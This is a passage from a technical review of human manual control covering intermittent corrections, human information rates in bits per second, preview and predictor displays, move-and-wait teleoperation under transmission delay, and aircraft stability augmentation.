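The best rival explanation deals with a different observation. People following a slowly moving target speed up and slow down two or three times a second, which looks like a series of separate corrections. Susilaradeya, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency*, argue that continuous feedback produces these bumps by itself. Random errors grow at the frequency where corrections arrive half a cycle late, while others shrink. The frequency should be:

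frequency of the bumps = 1 / (2 × total delay)

In a test of this, eight people pressed on two force sensors to follow a target around a circle. With no added delay, the bumps came about twice a second. Delaying the cursor by 0.1 seconds reduced the rate to 1.4 a second, and a 0.2-second delay reduced it to one. With an internal delay of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives 1.7, 1.25 and 1.0 a second, roughly matching the measured rates.

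In a second experiment, the cursor wobbled twice a second. With no added delay, people's corrections made the wobble worse. With 0.2 seconds of added delay, the same people reduced it, as the formula implies, because their corrections now arrived a full cycle late. The idea of a fixed internal clock does not predict this. People could also vary their finger force five times a second when following a beat, so their muscles were not the limit.

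These results mean that counting bumps in a trace is an unreliable way to count separate corrections. The target moved predictably, so the experiments did not test whether people respond late to a second surprise. Susilaradeya and colleagues' continuous model has no refractory period and cannot explain the double-step results. An experiment that combined unpredictable jumps with an added display delay would test both accounts at once.

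Most likely, people combine continuous and intermittent control. In their 2014 review, Loram and colleagues describe a fast continuous loop, with delays of about 0.06 to 0.12 seconds, that handles habitual reactions, and a slow intermittent loop that chooses new responses. They think tracking relies mainly on the slow loop, but their evidence doesn't establish this. *Intermittent Active Inference* (2026) also describes motor control as a combination of fast continuous reflexes and slower intermittent planning.

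Later research has not settled the argument. *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path* (2025) describes steering as a series of separate corrections that drivers make when they judge one necessary. *The impact of varying cursor latency on visuomotor tracking* (2026) reports that when the cursor was suddenly delayed, people made larger, slower movements with small corrections and moments of near-stillness. They may have been pausing to see the result of each movement, or just waiting for a slow target.

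### How far a deviation grows between corrections

Whether a person can control a process depends in practice on what the process does before they can respond. Extrapolating from the double-step experiment, an operator would take 0.43 seconds to respond to a reversal immediately after the first jump under velocity control, and 0.54 seconds under acceleration control. Half a second is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay when one unexpected change comes right after another.

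If a deviation grows at a rate λ and the operator corrects it every T seconds, it is multiplied by e^(λT) between corrections. A correction is never perfect. If it leaves a fraction of the deviation behind, that remainder grows until the next correction, so the operator gains ground only if:

fraction left behind < e^(−λT)

| Growth rate (per second) | Time to double | Growth in 0.5 s | Most a correction may leave behind | Growth in 0.35 s |
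|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 s | 1.6 times | 61% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 0.35 s | 2.7 times | 37% | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 0.23 s | 4.5 times | 22% | 2.9 times |
| 4 | 0.17 s | 7.4 times | 14% | 4.1 times |
| 6 | 0.12 s | 20 times | 5% | 8.2 times |

At a growth rate of 1, close to that of the dot in the tapping experiment, even a rough correction is good enough. At 4, the operator has to make each correction accurate to within 14 percent, and that margin includes any error in predicting where the dot will be. New disturbances make the requirement stricter.

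Waiting also reduces the range from which the operator can recover. For the runaway dot with a growth rate of 2, a delay of 0.2 seconds meant the operator had to react before the dot was 6.7 millimetres out. With a wait of half a second, the limit is 3.7 millimetres.

The fastest instabilities that people can control are hard to reconcile with such long gaps. An operator who reaches a critical score of 6.7 per second would see deviations grow tenfold in 0.35 seconds, and would have to remove more than 90 percent of the error with each correction. Balancing a stick on a finger is harder still. *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum* (Morasso, Nomura and colleagues, 2019) gives 32 centimetres as the shortest stick that even well-trained people can balance, with a feedback delay of about 0.23 seconds. If the stick is treated as a uniform rod, its lean grows at a rate of about 6.8 per second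 once it is falling. That is almost fivefold during the delay and about thirtyfold in half a second.

People who balance such a stick probably make more than two corrections a second, or combine planned corrections with faster reactions. The delay-times-growth limit is therefore the better guide to the fastest instability a trained person can control while concentrating on it. The half-second figure is more useful for unexpected events that require a change of direction.

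### Practice and predictability

It is still unknown whether training shortens the interval. The thirteen people had less than ten minutes to get used to acceleration control, and none of these experiments followed anyone through weeks of practice. The nearest evidence is earlier work, summarized by Loram and colleagues, in which people kept adjusting at the same rate when a load became more unstable and needed faster corrections. This suggests a limit in the person, or at least a strong preference, but it doesn't show what months of training might do.

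The refractory duration more than doubled from position to acceleration control, so it is not a fixed property of the nervous system. Van de Kamp and colleagues suspect that people choose it to suit the machine, taking longer when they must consider speed as well as position. A designer who turns acceleration control into velocity control might shorten it from about 0.55 to 0.35 seconds without any training.

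Practice can also make each correction more accurate, which the table shows is essential at high growth rates. It can teach the operator what to expect, which helps because, as the 2022 balance study notes, refractoriness disappears when the stimuli are predictable. A driver who sees an S-bend ahead can plan both turns of the wheel before entering it, but if two unexpected gusts came from opposite sides, the correction for the second would be late.

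## How many bits per second a person can put into control

Someone who makes only two corrections a second can still control a fairly fast process if each correction is accurate enough. An information rate, in bits per second, combines how often a person makes corrections with how accurately they make them. Psychologists began measuring such rates in the early 1950s, soon after Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948.

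### Bits per second and radians per second

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A choice among four carries two bits, among eight carries three, and among N carries log₂N bits. If some alternatives are more likely than others, the choice carries less information on average because an observer could partly guess it.

Control bandwidth, in radians per second, does not specify how accurately an operator follows a target within that range of frequencies. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel connects the two quantities:

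maximum information rate = frequency range × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

The frequency range here is in cycles per second. Suppose two operators both follow a target at frequencies up to 5 radians per second, or 0.8 cycles per second. If the noise in the first operator's movements has a third of the signal's power, the rate is at most 1.6 bits per second. If the second operator's noise has a hundredth of the signal's power, the rate is at most 5.3 bits per second.

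### Choosing a key and hitting a target

In 1952, W. E. Hick had people press a key to match whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. A year later, Ray Hyman repeated the experiment with the choices measured in bits and found that reaction time increased linearly with the number of bits, a relation now called the Hick-Hyman law. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review of human information rates by Zheng and Meister (2024), puts the information rate in this kind of task at about 5 bits per second. At that rate, going from four lamps to eight, which adds one bit, would delay the response by about 0.2 seconds.

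Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, applied the same idea to aimed movements. Sixteen college men tapped back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, for 15 seconds at a time. Fitts varied the width of the plates and the distance between their centres, and defined the difficulty of a movement as:

difficulty in bits = log₂(2 × distance / width)

For a plate 1 inch wide and 8 inches away, the difficulty is log₂16, or 4 bits. The men took 0.357 seconds per tap on average, which gives 11.2 bits per second. A quarter-inch plate 2 inches away has the same difficulty, and so does a 2-inch plate 16 inches away. Taps on these took 0.392 and 0.388 seconds, so an eightfold change in distance hardly affected the time as long as the width changed in proportion. A stylus sixteen times heavier raised the time for the 1-inch plate only to 0.373 seconds, which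 suggests that muscle strength was not the main limit.

Fitts also had people move washers between posts and pins between holes. The best rates across all the tasks were about 10 to 12 bits per second. The factor of 2 in the formula is arbitrary, as Fitts acknowledged, and adds one bit to every movement. Without it, the 1-inch plate would have a difficulty of 3 bits and the rate would be 8.4 bits per second. The formula also leaves out the direction of the movement and the finger movements used to grasp a pin.

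The rate also depends on the input device. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second when pointing with a mouse but stayed below 0.5 with a brain-computer interface.

### Information in continuous tracking

Jerome Elkind and his colleague Sprague measured how much information people transmit in simple tracking, as did Edward Crossman, but engineers were soon unsure which of several possible measures was right. Crossman had people turn a handwheel to follow a course drawn on moving paper, then calculated how much information the course and their response shared after allowing for the lag. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, point out that this measure mixes movements that predict the course with movements that correct errors.

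The crossover model gives a rough estimate of the information rate that tracking requires. To reproduce a random signal, an operator must transmit at least log₂(signal power / error power) bits per second for each hertz of the signal's frequency range. In the earlier velocity-control case, with an input up to 2.5 radians per second and a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second, this adds up to just under 2 bits per second, far below Fitts's figures even though the operators were highly trained.

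Lam and Zénon tried to isolate the information people use to correct errors. Eleven people followed a moving target with a joystick, and the researchers varied how predictable the target's motion was. They estimated how much the target's earlier position improved a prediction of the joystick's position that already used the joystick's own recent positions. For ten of the eleven people, the relevant target position was from 0.23 to 0.27 seconds earlier.

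The rate ranged from 1 to 12 bits per second and rose as the target became less predictable. People apparently tried harder when doing so improved their tracking, so a low rate may reflect an easy task rather than a limit on the person's ability. The absolute values are less certain than the trend because the rate was calculated by multiplying the information in each frame by 60 frames a second. An error of 0.02 bits per frame would therefore change the result by 1.2 bits per second.

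### The ten-bits estimate

Zheng and Meister collected measurements of many activities and concluded that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second. Their method counts only differences that matter to the task, so for a typist it counts which keys are struck but not how hard. A fast typist strikes ten keys a second, and English text carries about one bit per character because each letter is so predictable from the ones before it, which gives a rate of about 10 bits per second.

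They estimate the information rate of perception in the same way. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holding blindfolded solver inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting, which gives 11.8 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choice reactions | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 |
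| Typing English | 10 |
| Fitts's movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech | 39 |

These figures span almost a factor of ten, so 10 bits per second is an order of magnitude rather than a fixed human constant. Some of the spread comes from how the bits were counted. The figure for speech, for example, still includes much of the redundancy in language. Every figure is tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye.

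The main objection is that this method leaves out the fast regulation of the body. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. Jiang (2026) makes a similar distinction in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. When someone turns a face of a Rubik's cube, the ten-bits estimate counts the single choice of move but not the many fine adjustments that the fingers, muscles and sense of touch make to carry it out.

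Zheng and Meister's discussion of unconscious processing doesn't answer an objection about balance, because it concerns what the brain learns from images. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes absorbed only about two bits of information about the orientation of lines. Elsewhere they distinguish an "outer brain", which handles sensory and motor signals at high rates, from an "inner brain", which makes slow decisions. This distinction comes close to conceding the objection, and it means that 10 bits per second is an estimate for choices rather than a limit on all human control.

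### One bit for each doubling

The data-rate theorem gives the least information that any controller, human or automatic, needs to stabilize an unstable linear process. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, state it in terms of growth rates, which convert to bits when divided by the natural logarithm of 2:

minimum information rate = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / 0.693 bits per second

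The sum covers every independent way in which the process can run away. Stable motions add nothing.

The reasoning is the same as for separate corrections. Suppose a controller knows only that a deviation lies within some range. Each time the deviation doubles, so does that range, and the controller needs one bit of information to halve it again. A deviation that grows at a rate of 5 per second doubles every 0.139 seconds, so the controller needs 1/0.139, or about 7.2, bits per second. With two corrections a second, each would have to supply 3.6 bits.

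This information rate is higher than people achieve in choice reactions but lower than they achieve in Fitts's tasks or typing, so a person should be able to stabilize the process if information rate were the only limit. But an operator with a delay of 0.15 seconds would be expected to lose control at a growth rate of about 4.4, so the delay is the stricter limit for this operator.

The best critical tracking score, 6.7 per second, corresponds to 9.7 bits per second. Its closeness to the ten-bits estimate is probably a coincidence. A fixed delay does not change the theorem's minimum bit rate, because a perfect controller could predict what happens during the delay. Human operators do much worse as the delay grows, even if the display shows the same information.

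Stick balancing suggests that control can exceed 10 bits per second. The shortest stick that trained people can balance on a finger falls at a growth rate of about 6.8 per second, and it can fall forwards or sideways. The rates for the two directions add up to 13.6 per second, so the person needs at least 19.6 bits per second. Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two, so this figure does not refute their order of magnitude. Standing upright requires a minimum of only 2.9 bits per second for both directions, because a standing body topples at a growth rate of roughly 1 per second. Sauerbrei's much higher rates would have to come from the accuracy of the movements and the number of joints, rather than from stability alone.

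### The cost of accuracy

The theorem gives the rate needed to stop a deviation from growing without limit, which may still leave the error unacceptably large. Leighton and colleagues derived a bound that includes accuracy. The controller's information rate must at least match the rate at which uncertainty about the process would start to grow if control stopped. For a runaway dot that also receives random pushes, this gives:

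minimum information rate = (λ + W / 2σ²) / 0.693

W is the variance the pushes add each second, and σ is the rms error the operator must achieve. With a growth rate of 5 per second and pushes that add 10 square millimetres a second, keeping the error to 2 millimetres takes at least 9 bits per second. Keeping it to 1 millimetre takes at least 14, and half a millimetre at least 36. A person might therefore be able to keep the dot on the screen but not hold it as still as the task requires.

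An adequate average rate does not prevent occasional large errors either. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, when a controller gets its information through certain common kinds of noisy channel, the probability of a deviation falls only slowly as its size increases. This matters for keeping a car in its lane, because one large deviation can cause a crash. The simple theorem also assumes a linear process. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that keeping a nonlinear process near a point is a different problem from bringing it back from far away.

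### Combining fast and accurate corrections

Nerves cannot easily provide both speed and accuracy. Thick fibres conduct faster than thin ones, but fewer of them fit into a nerve of a given size, so a fast pathway tends to carry less information. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019), Yorie Nakahira and colleagues explain how people control their movements well despite this trade-off. A fast, coarse layer works with a slow, accurate one, and the combination performs better than either could alone. Nakahira and colleagues call this a diversity-enabled sweet spot. A companion paper, *Fitts' Law for speed-accuracy trade-off describes a diversity-enabled sweet spot* (2019), applies the idea to aimed movements.

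*Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) uses cycling as an example of a task that seems to need more speed and accuracy than nerves can supply. A cyclist can see a bend well before reaching it, so there is time to plan the steering slowly and accurately. A bump arrives with little warning and needs a quick response, even if it is a rough one.

The rough response can leave the slow layer much less to correct. Suppose a bump causes a deviation of 1 millimetre that grows exponentially at a rate of 5 per second. By the time a slow layer with a delay of 0.25 seconds acts, the deviation has grown to 3.5 millimetres. If a fast layer removes three-quarters of the deviation after 0.06 seconds, only 0.9 millimetres rem
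ain when the slow layer acts.

Layering also helps to explain how someone who makes only a few choices a second can ride a bicycle. The fast layer uses information that is not counted in the rider's choices. But the fast layer helps only if the person's reflexes act on the process being controlled, which they do not when someone steers a remote vehicle by video.

### Using a bit rate to judge a process

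An analyst can use the data-rate theorem to rule out manual control of very fast processes without measuring any operator's delay. Controlling a process with a growth rate of 20 per second requires at least 29 bits per second, more than twice the highest rate in Fitts's tasks or in Lam and Zénon's tracking experiment.

Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The growth rate of 5 passed, although a typical trained operator would probably lose control at that rate. The analyst still has to check the delay, the accuracy required and whether the stick has enough authority to bring the process back.

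The human rate should also come from a similar task. Someone who reads at 40 bits per second cannot steer at that rate, and a rate measured with a mouse does not apply to a brain-computer interface. In tracking, the analyst should make the target less predictable until the rate stops rising. Otherwise, the measured rate may be below the person's limit because the task demanded no more.

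## Showing the operator what is coming

An operator who can see where a target is going can start a movement before any error appears, which helps make up for their own delay. In 1960 Krendel and McRuer described three stages of skill, each relying less on the error than the one before. At the compensatory stage, the operator responds only to the error. At the pursuit stage, they follow the target's and the machine's motion separately and respond directly to the target. At the precognitive stage, they know the coming motion so well that they can make a rehearsed movement with little feedback, as a driver might when backing into the same garage every evening.

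The stage a person reaches depends on the display, the machine and the target as well as on practice. A pursuit display differs very little from a compensatory one. It shows the target and the output as two marks instead of showing only the distance between them, so the operator can respond to the target, the output, the error or any mixture of these. In *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) think a universal model of pursuit tracking is so hard to build because of this variety of strategies. A preview display adds the target's future path, like the road ahead of a car.

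### How looking ahead removes the lag

The gentle operator in the first example has velocity control, a gain of 2.5 per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the target sways at 1 radian per second, the dot moves as far as the target but about 0.4 seconds late. The dot has to lag because the operator moves it only in response to an error, and the delay limits how much a higher gain could reduce the lag.

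Now suppose the operator steers towards the place where the target will be in 0.4 seconds and changes nothing else. The look ahead and the lag cancel almost exactly:

| Frequency of the sway | Error without preview | Error when steering by the target 0.4 s ahead | Error if a gust causes the sway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 40% | under 1% | 40% |
| 2 rad/s | 79% | 2% | 79% |

A person would do worse than this, because the calculation leaves out the remnant, the muscles and the difficulty of judging a point 0.4 seconds ahead. The last column applies with or without preview, because a gust pushes the dot without warning and the operator can correct it only through feedback.

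Looking ahead also takes little effort. In simulations from *Effects of Preview on Human Control Behavior in Tracking Tasks* (van der El, Pool and colleagues, 2018), the operator moved the stick as much when aiming at a target up to 1.5 seconds ahead as when aiming at the present one, and made the same movements earlier.

### The far viewpoint and the near viewpoint

The model behind those simulations assumes that people use two points on the path ahead. The far viewpoint does most of the work. The operator smooths the target's path around it and compares the result with the machine's present position:

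internal error = Kf / (1 + jωTl) × (target τf seconds ahead) − (output now)

The look-ahead time τf sets how far ahead the far viewpoint is. Kf is the share of the target's motion that the operator tries to follow, and Tl sets how heavily they smooth it. The operator then responds to the internal error as they would to the error on a compensatory display, and the crossover model describes this feedback response.

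Estimates for one person put the far viewpoint 0.55 seconds ahead under position control, 0.70 under velocity control and 0.99 under acceleration control. Operators need to look further ahead when a machine is more sluggish because it adds more lag.

The near viewpoint handles fast wiggles in the path, which the smoothing removes. To see what it has to supply, van der El and colleagues worked out how an operator would have to respond to the target to follow it perfectly:

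perfect response to target = response to output + 1 / controlled element

Under velocity control, the last term means the stick should copy the target's speed. The model's near-viewpoint response does roughly this, using a point τn seconds ahead. This response is open loop, so the operator needs to know the machine well.

In the simulations, adding this response reduced the error only slightly and required much more stick movement. That may be why some people seem not to use it. Without it, the simulated dot cut the corners of the path.

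### Eight people and eight preview times

Van der El, Padmos and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Preview Time in Manual Tracking Tasks*, first calculated how much preview is enough. For each preview time from 0 to 2 seconds, they chose the gain, smoothing and far viewpoint that gave the smallest error while keeping a phase margin of at least 20 degrees. They took the delay, muscle response and lead from earlier experiments. The critical preview time, at which the predicted error stopped falling, was about 0.6 seconds for velocity control and 1.15 seconds for acceleration control.

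They then tested eight men aged 23 to 54, from novices to experienced trackers. The men used a side-stick to follow a target whose motion combined 20 sine waves, with most of its power below 1.5 radians per second, while a smaller disturbance at other frequencies moved the dot. Each man tried both types of control with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2 seconds of preview. He did at least eight runs of each condition, continuing until his error had been steady for five in a row.

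The results agreed well with the prediction:

| | Velocity control | Acceleration control |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted critical preview time | 0.6 s | 1.15 s |
| Preview time at which measured error levelled off | 0.5–0.75 s | 1–1.66 s |
| Preview needed before a near-viewpoint response appeared | about 0.5 s | about 0.75 s |

With too little preview, the men placed their far viewpoint at the end of the visible path, as the model predicted. With more than enough, most eventually stopped using the end, although some kept aiming at it even when the preview was well beyond the critical time. Nearly all the improvement was in following the target. The error at the disturbance frequencies hardly changed, which is consistent with the gust calculation.

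As the preview grew, the men's delay under velocity control also fell, from about 0.3 to 0.2 seconds. Under acceleration control, they generated much less lead, with its time constant falling from 2.7 to 1.5 seconds. So a longer view of the path seems to have made the feedback part of the task easier as well.

This is a good test of the model because nobody fitted the critical times to the new data. But it is coarse, particularly for acceleration control, where the measured range is more than half a second wide. The model also predicted smaller errors than the men made under acceleration control, probably because it left out the remnant. In that condition, the men's error rose slightly between 1.66 and 2 seconds of preview. Van der El and colleagues could not tell whether the extra path distracted the men or encouraged them to relax, or whether the rise meant nothing in so small a sample.

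The two critical times depend on the feedback gain and the task, so the same values can't be assumed for other designs. A higher gain shortens the critical time because the machine closes on the target sooner. In earlier experiments, the critical time ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds across tasks.

### Where people look, and what they use

Eye movements give some independent evidence about the two viewpoints. In *Relating Human Gaze and Manual Control Behavior in Preview Tracking Tasks*, Rezunenko, van der El and colleagues (2018) had eight people track with velocity control and 1.5 seconds of preview. In some runs they hid the first half second of the path, and in others the stretch from 0.35 to 0.85 seconds ahead. Hiding either stretch made tracking worse, so both contain information that people use.

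Yet people seldom looked at the far viewpoint. Their gaze usually rested about 0.15 seconds ahead, and they presumably saw the rest of the path with their peripheral vision. When the near stretch was blank, they often looked into the gap, perhaps to keep both the dot and the remaining path in view. An eye tracker alone would therefore give a poor estimate of how far ahead someone is planning. The tracker's readings also drifted during the experiment, so small differences in gaze position mean little.

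*How humans use preview information in manual control* (van der El, 2018) reports eight experiments, in which near viewpoints ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds ahead and far viewpoints from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. The last four experiments gradually turned the laboratory task into driving on a winding road by adding perspective, physical motion, an outside view and a lane with edges. People kept responding to the far viewpoint through all of these changes, but evidence of a response to the near viewpoint became scarce. In the driving tasks, people seemed to steer by the angle between the car's heading and a smoothed aim point on the road.

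That is encouraging for applying tracking models to driving, and it gives a simple way to check whether drivers can see far enough ahead to steer in poor visibility. At 20 metres per second, fog that hides the road beyond 15 metres leaves a driver 0.75 seconds of preview. This might be enough for velocity control but would be too little for acceleration control, and controlling lateral position in the lane is closer to acceleration control. The check does not cover stopping in time, which needs a far longer view.

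### Quickened displays

Unlike preview, which shows more of the target, quickening changes how the display shows the machine. It adds the machine's speed, and sometimes its acceleration, to the displayed position, which supplies the lead that acceleration control requires. Birmingham and Taylor (1954), in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, argued that people respond more precisely and consistently when their task is simpler, at least for short periods. They wanted equipment that let the operator act "only as a simple amplifier", moving the stick in proportion to what they see.

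Tomizuka and Tam, in *An Extension of the Quickened Display for Manual Control*, calculated suitable weights for an element one step harder than acceleration control, where a steady stick makes the acceleration itself keep growing. Most people cannot control such an element from the error alone. One of their better settings comes to:

shown position = position + 2.1 × speed + 2.2 × acceleration

Suppose the dot is 10 millimetres to the left of a fixed mark, moving right at 3 millimetres per second and accelerating at 1.7 millimetres per second squared. The added velocity and acceleration terms come to 6.3 and 3.7 millimetres, so the display shows the dot on the mark. Any further movement makes the display show the dot past the mark, so the operator begins to slow it down while it is still well short. Once the dot stops, the added terms vanish and the display shows its true position.

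If the target moves, the same terms cause an error. When the target travels at a steady 2 millimetres per second and the dot keeps pace with it, the display shows the dot 4.2 millimetres ahead of its true position. An operator who lines up the two marks will trail the target by 4.2 millimetres and see no error.

Tomizuka and Tam's remedy is to use the target's future path to shift the displayed target in a matching way. With a randomly moving target, about 2 seconds of preview gave nearly all the benefit, roughly halving the rms error compared with ordinary quickening. Sudden steps in the target required 4 to 5 seconds. They did not test disturbances, and they assumed instruments could measure the speed and acceleration directly.

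Even with this correction, the screen does not show where the machine is. This may not matter to a pilot holding a steady height, but anyone who has to judge clearance from an obstacle needs a separate display of the true position.

### Predictor displays

A predictor display shows the machine's present position and a calculated path of where it will go. Ziebolz and Paynter proposed the usual method in 1953, and Charles Kelley developed it from 1960. A computer solves the machine's equations much faster than real time, starting from its present state, and draws the result. Then it takes a new measurement and starts again. In the optimal control model, skilled operators are assumed to make such predictions internally, but people predict less accurately the further ahead they look.

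The computer also needs an assumption about what the operator will do next. Warner (1969) distinguishes several in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*. On-line prediction assumes that the operator will hold the controls where they are. Off-line prediction assumes some change, such as returning the controls to neutral after a short pause, an assumption that worked better than other simple ones in Kelley's submarine task. With exploratory prediction, the operator tries a command on the model and sends it to the real machine only if the predicted path looks right.

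An operator with on-line prediction has to search for the right command by moving the real controls, which wastes fuel and could be dangerous in an aircraft. In a simulated spacecraft rendezvous that Warner cites, off-line prediction used 16 to 30 percent less fuel than on-line prediction.

In Warner's own experiment, people had to stop a drifting mass at a target as quickly as possible, using a controller that could only push at full force in either direction or not at all. With an ordinary display, performance generally worsened as people had to predict further ahead in their heads. With exploratory prediction, they timed their reversals about equally well however far ahead the prediction had to reach. On-line prediction was nearly as good, as long as people had enough time to decide.

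### Turning a slow ship

An invented ship shows what a predictor adds. With its rudder held over, the ship turns at 0.5 degrees per second. When the helmsman centres the rudder, the turn dies away with a time constant of 30 seconds, so the ship keeps swinging:

further turn after centring = present turn rate × 30 seconds = 15 degrees

The helmsman wants to turn from a heading of 0 to 60 degrees. If they centre the rudder when the compass reads 60, the ship ends up at 75. They should centre it at 45, but they can't tell this from the compass.

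The computer takes a tenth of a second to calculate the ship's path for the next 90 seconds, assuming that the rudder is centred now. In that time the ship completes 95 percent of its remaining swing. At a heading of 30 degrees, the predicted path ends just short of 45, so the helmsman keeps turning. At 45 degrees, it ends just short of 60, so they centre the rudder. They now only have to compare a line on the screen with the heading they want. An on-line predictor would be less useful here, because it would show the ship turning through another 45 degrees with the rudder still over.

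If the ship is more heavily loaded than the model assumes and its real time constant is 36 seconds, it will swing 18 degrees after the rudder is centred and finish 3 degrees too far round. A wind that turns it at an extra 0.05 degrees per second would add 4.5 degrees over the 90 seconds. Fresh measurements soon reveal both errors in the prediction, so the helmsman can still correct for them.

An inexact model can still help the operator. Warner describes work by Bernotat in which even inaccurate predictions gave better control than none. Kelley found the same, although with a worse model the prediction was useful over a shorter span and people took longer to learn. Kelley's subjects also chose shorter spans as their submarine went faster. A designer should therefore base the span on the time the machine takes to respond, then check how far the model departs from the real machine's behavior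 over that time.

### Moving and waiting

Remote control over long distances adds a delay that no training can shorten. A command takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and the camera picture takes as long to come back. *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966) describes an experiment from the early 1960s in which J. L. Adams had people steer a robot vehicle at less than 2 miles per hour. They kept it on target 98 percent of the time without a delay, 85 percent with a delay of half a second, 55 percent with one second and 25 percent with two.

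Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most people operating a remote arm adopted a move-and-wait strategy without being told to. They made a movement open loop, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. This avoids the growing oscillation that comes from correcting an error that has already changed. The pauses people made with a suddenly delayed cursor may have served the same purpose.

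Ferrell's arm could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, watching through a video link that Black could delay by 3.5 seconds. All three alternated between moving and waiting without being told to.

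The time the students took rose in proportion to the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. If a job takes 6 seconds without a delay and the operator has to stop eight times, the waits add 28 seconds. The final positioning needed many more stops than large movements did, so the delay added the most time where the job required precision. The students also struggled to hold the control arm still while they waited. Even breathing could move it enough to spoil a fine alignment.

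Move-and-wait depends on the work not moving while the operator waits. A block on a table will be in the same place 3.5 seconds later, but a deviation that doubles every 2 seconds will have more than tripled.

### A predictor for driving on the Moon

The operator of a vehicle that keeps moving cannot wait out the delay either. At 5 miles per hour, the vehicle travels 19 feet during a delay of 2.6 seconds. Leslie and colleagues tested whether a predictor could help by having thirty Stanford students steer a simulated lunar vehicle along a winding road at a constant speed. A computer added up the steering commands of the last 2.6 seconds and placed a marker on the television picture where those commands would take the vehicle. The students tried to keep the marker on the road.

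On flat ground, the predictor helped at every speed. The table gives the spread of the steering error as a multiple of its value with no delay, calculated from the published ratios of variances.

| Speed | Delay, no predictor | Delay with predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 mph | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 mph | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 mph | 11.2 | 6.7 |

Across all speeds and terrains, the predictor reduced the spread by 11 to 42 percent. The gain was reliable, but the students still steered several times worse than they did without a delay. P. W. Braisted had reported a much larger gain in 1963 after testing the same kind of predictor with a real vehicle on a football field. In that test, people drove nearly as well as they did with no delay.

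Some of the difference may come from what the students could already see. The picture often showed as much road as the vehicle would cover in several delays, so they had preview without the marker and could ignore it. Nobody checked how much they used the marker. It was also sometimes misleading on rough ground, because the computer did not allow for the vehicle's rolling and pitching.

Most of the students thought the predictor gave them little or no help, although it improved their steering. Leslie and colleagues suspected that the students were frustrated at failing to keep the marker exactly on the road, and that they might have done better if they had trusted the predictor more.

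The marker could show only the effects of commands the driver had already given. If a rock unexpectedly turned the vehicle, the computer could not include the turn until it had happened. The driver would then take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the correction would take another 2.6 seconds to arrive, for a total delay of 2.8 seconds. By the delay-times-growth limit, an operator with this delay who responds only to the present error could not stabilize anything that doubled in less than about 1.9 seconds.

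## Changing the machine's dynamics to suit the pilot

Besides adding preview or predictor displays, an engineer can change how the machine itself responds to the stick so that it is easier to control. Aircraft designers call this stability augmentation. In the simplest version, a gyroscope measures how fast the aircraft is rotating, and an automatic controller moves the control surfaces to oppose part of that rotation.

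### From acceleration control to velocity control

Suppose a pilot's stick sets how quickly the pitch rate changes, where the pitch rate is the speed at which the nose rises or falls. This is acceleration control of the pitch angle. The automatic controller now subtracts a correction proportional to the measured pitch rate:

change in pitch rate per second = c × stick − a × pitch rate

Here c is the power of the stick and a is the strength of the feedback. If a is 10 per second and the pilot holds the stick at a constant deflection, the pitch rate gets 95 percent of the way to a fixed value in 0.3 seconds. Without the feedback, the nose would rotate ever faster. For movements slower than 0.3 seconds, the stick therefore sets the pitch rate, which is velocity control.

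In the earlier worked case, operators with acceleration control had a crossover frequency of 3.25 radians per second, a delay of 0.33 seconds and a phase margin of 29 degrees. At that frequency, the augmented element lags the stick by 108 degrees instead of 180. The pilot hardly needs to supply lead, so the delay can fall towards the 0.18 seconds of velocity control:

phase margin = 90° − 18° − 57.3° × (3.25 × 0.18) = 38°

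The margin grows even though the pilot does less. However, less control authority is left for manoeuvres, because the surfaces use some of their travel to oppose the rotation.

### Fly-by-wire

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, only electronic connections link the stick to the main control surfaces. The stick position therefore need not correspond to any surface position. The computer can treat it as a request for a certain motion and work out how to produce it:

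1. The pilot moves the stick, asking for a pitch rate of, say, 5 degrees per second.
2. Sensors measure the actual pitch rate.
3. The computer calculates new surface positions from the difference between the two and from the running total of that difference.
4. Hydraulic actuators move the surfaces, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

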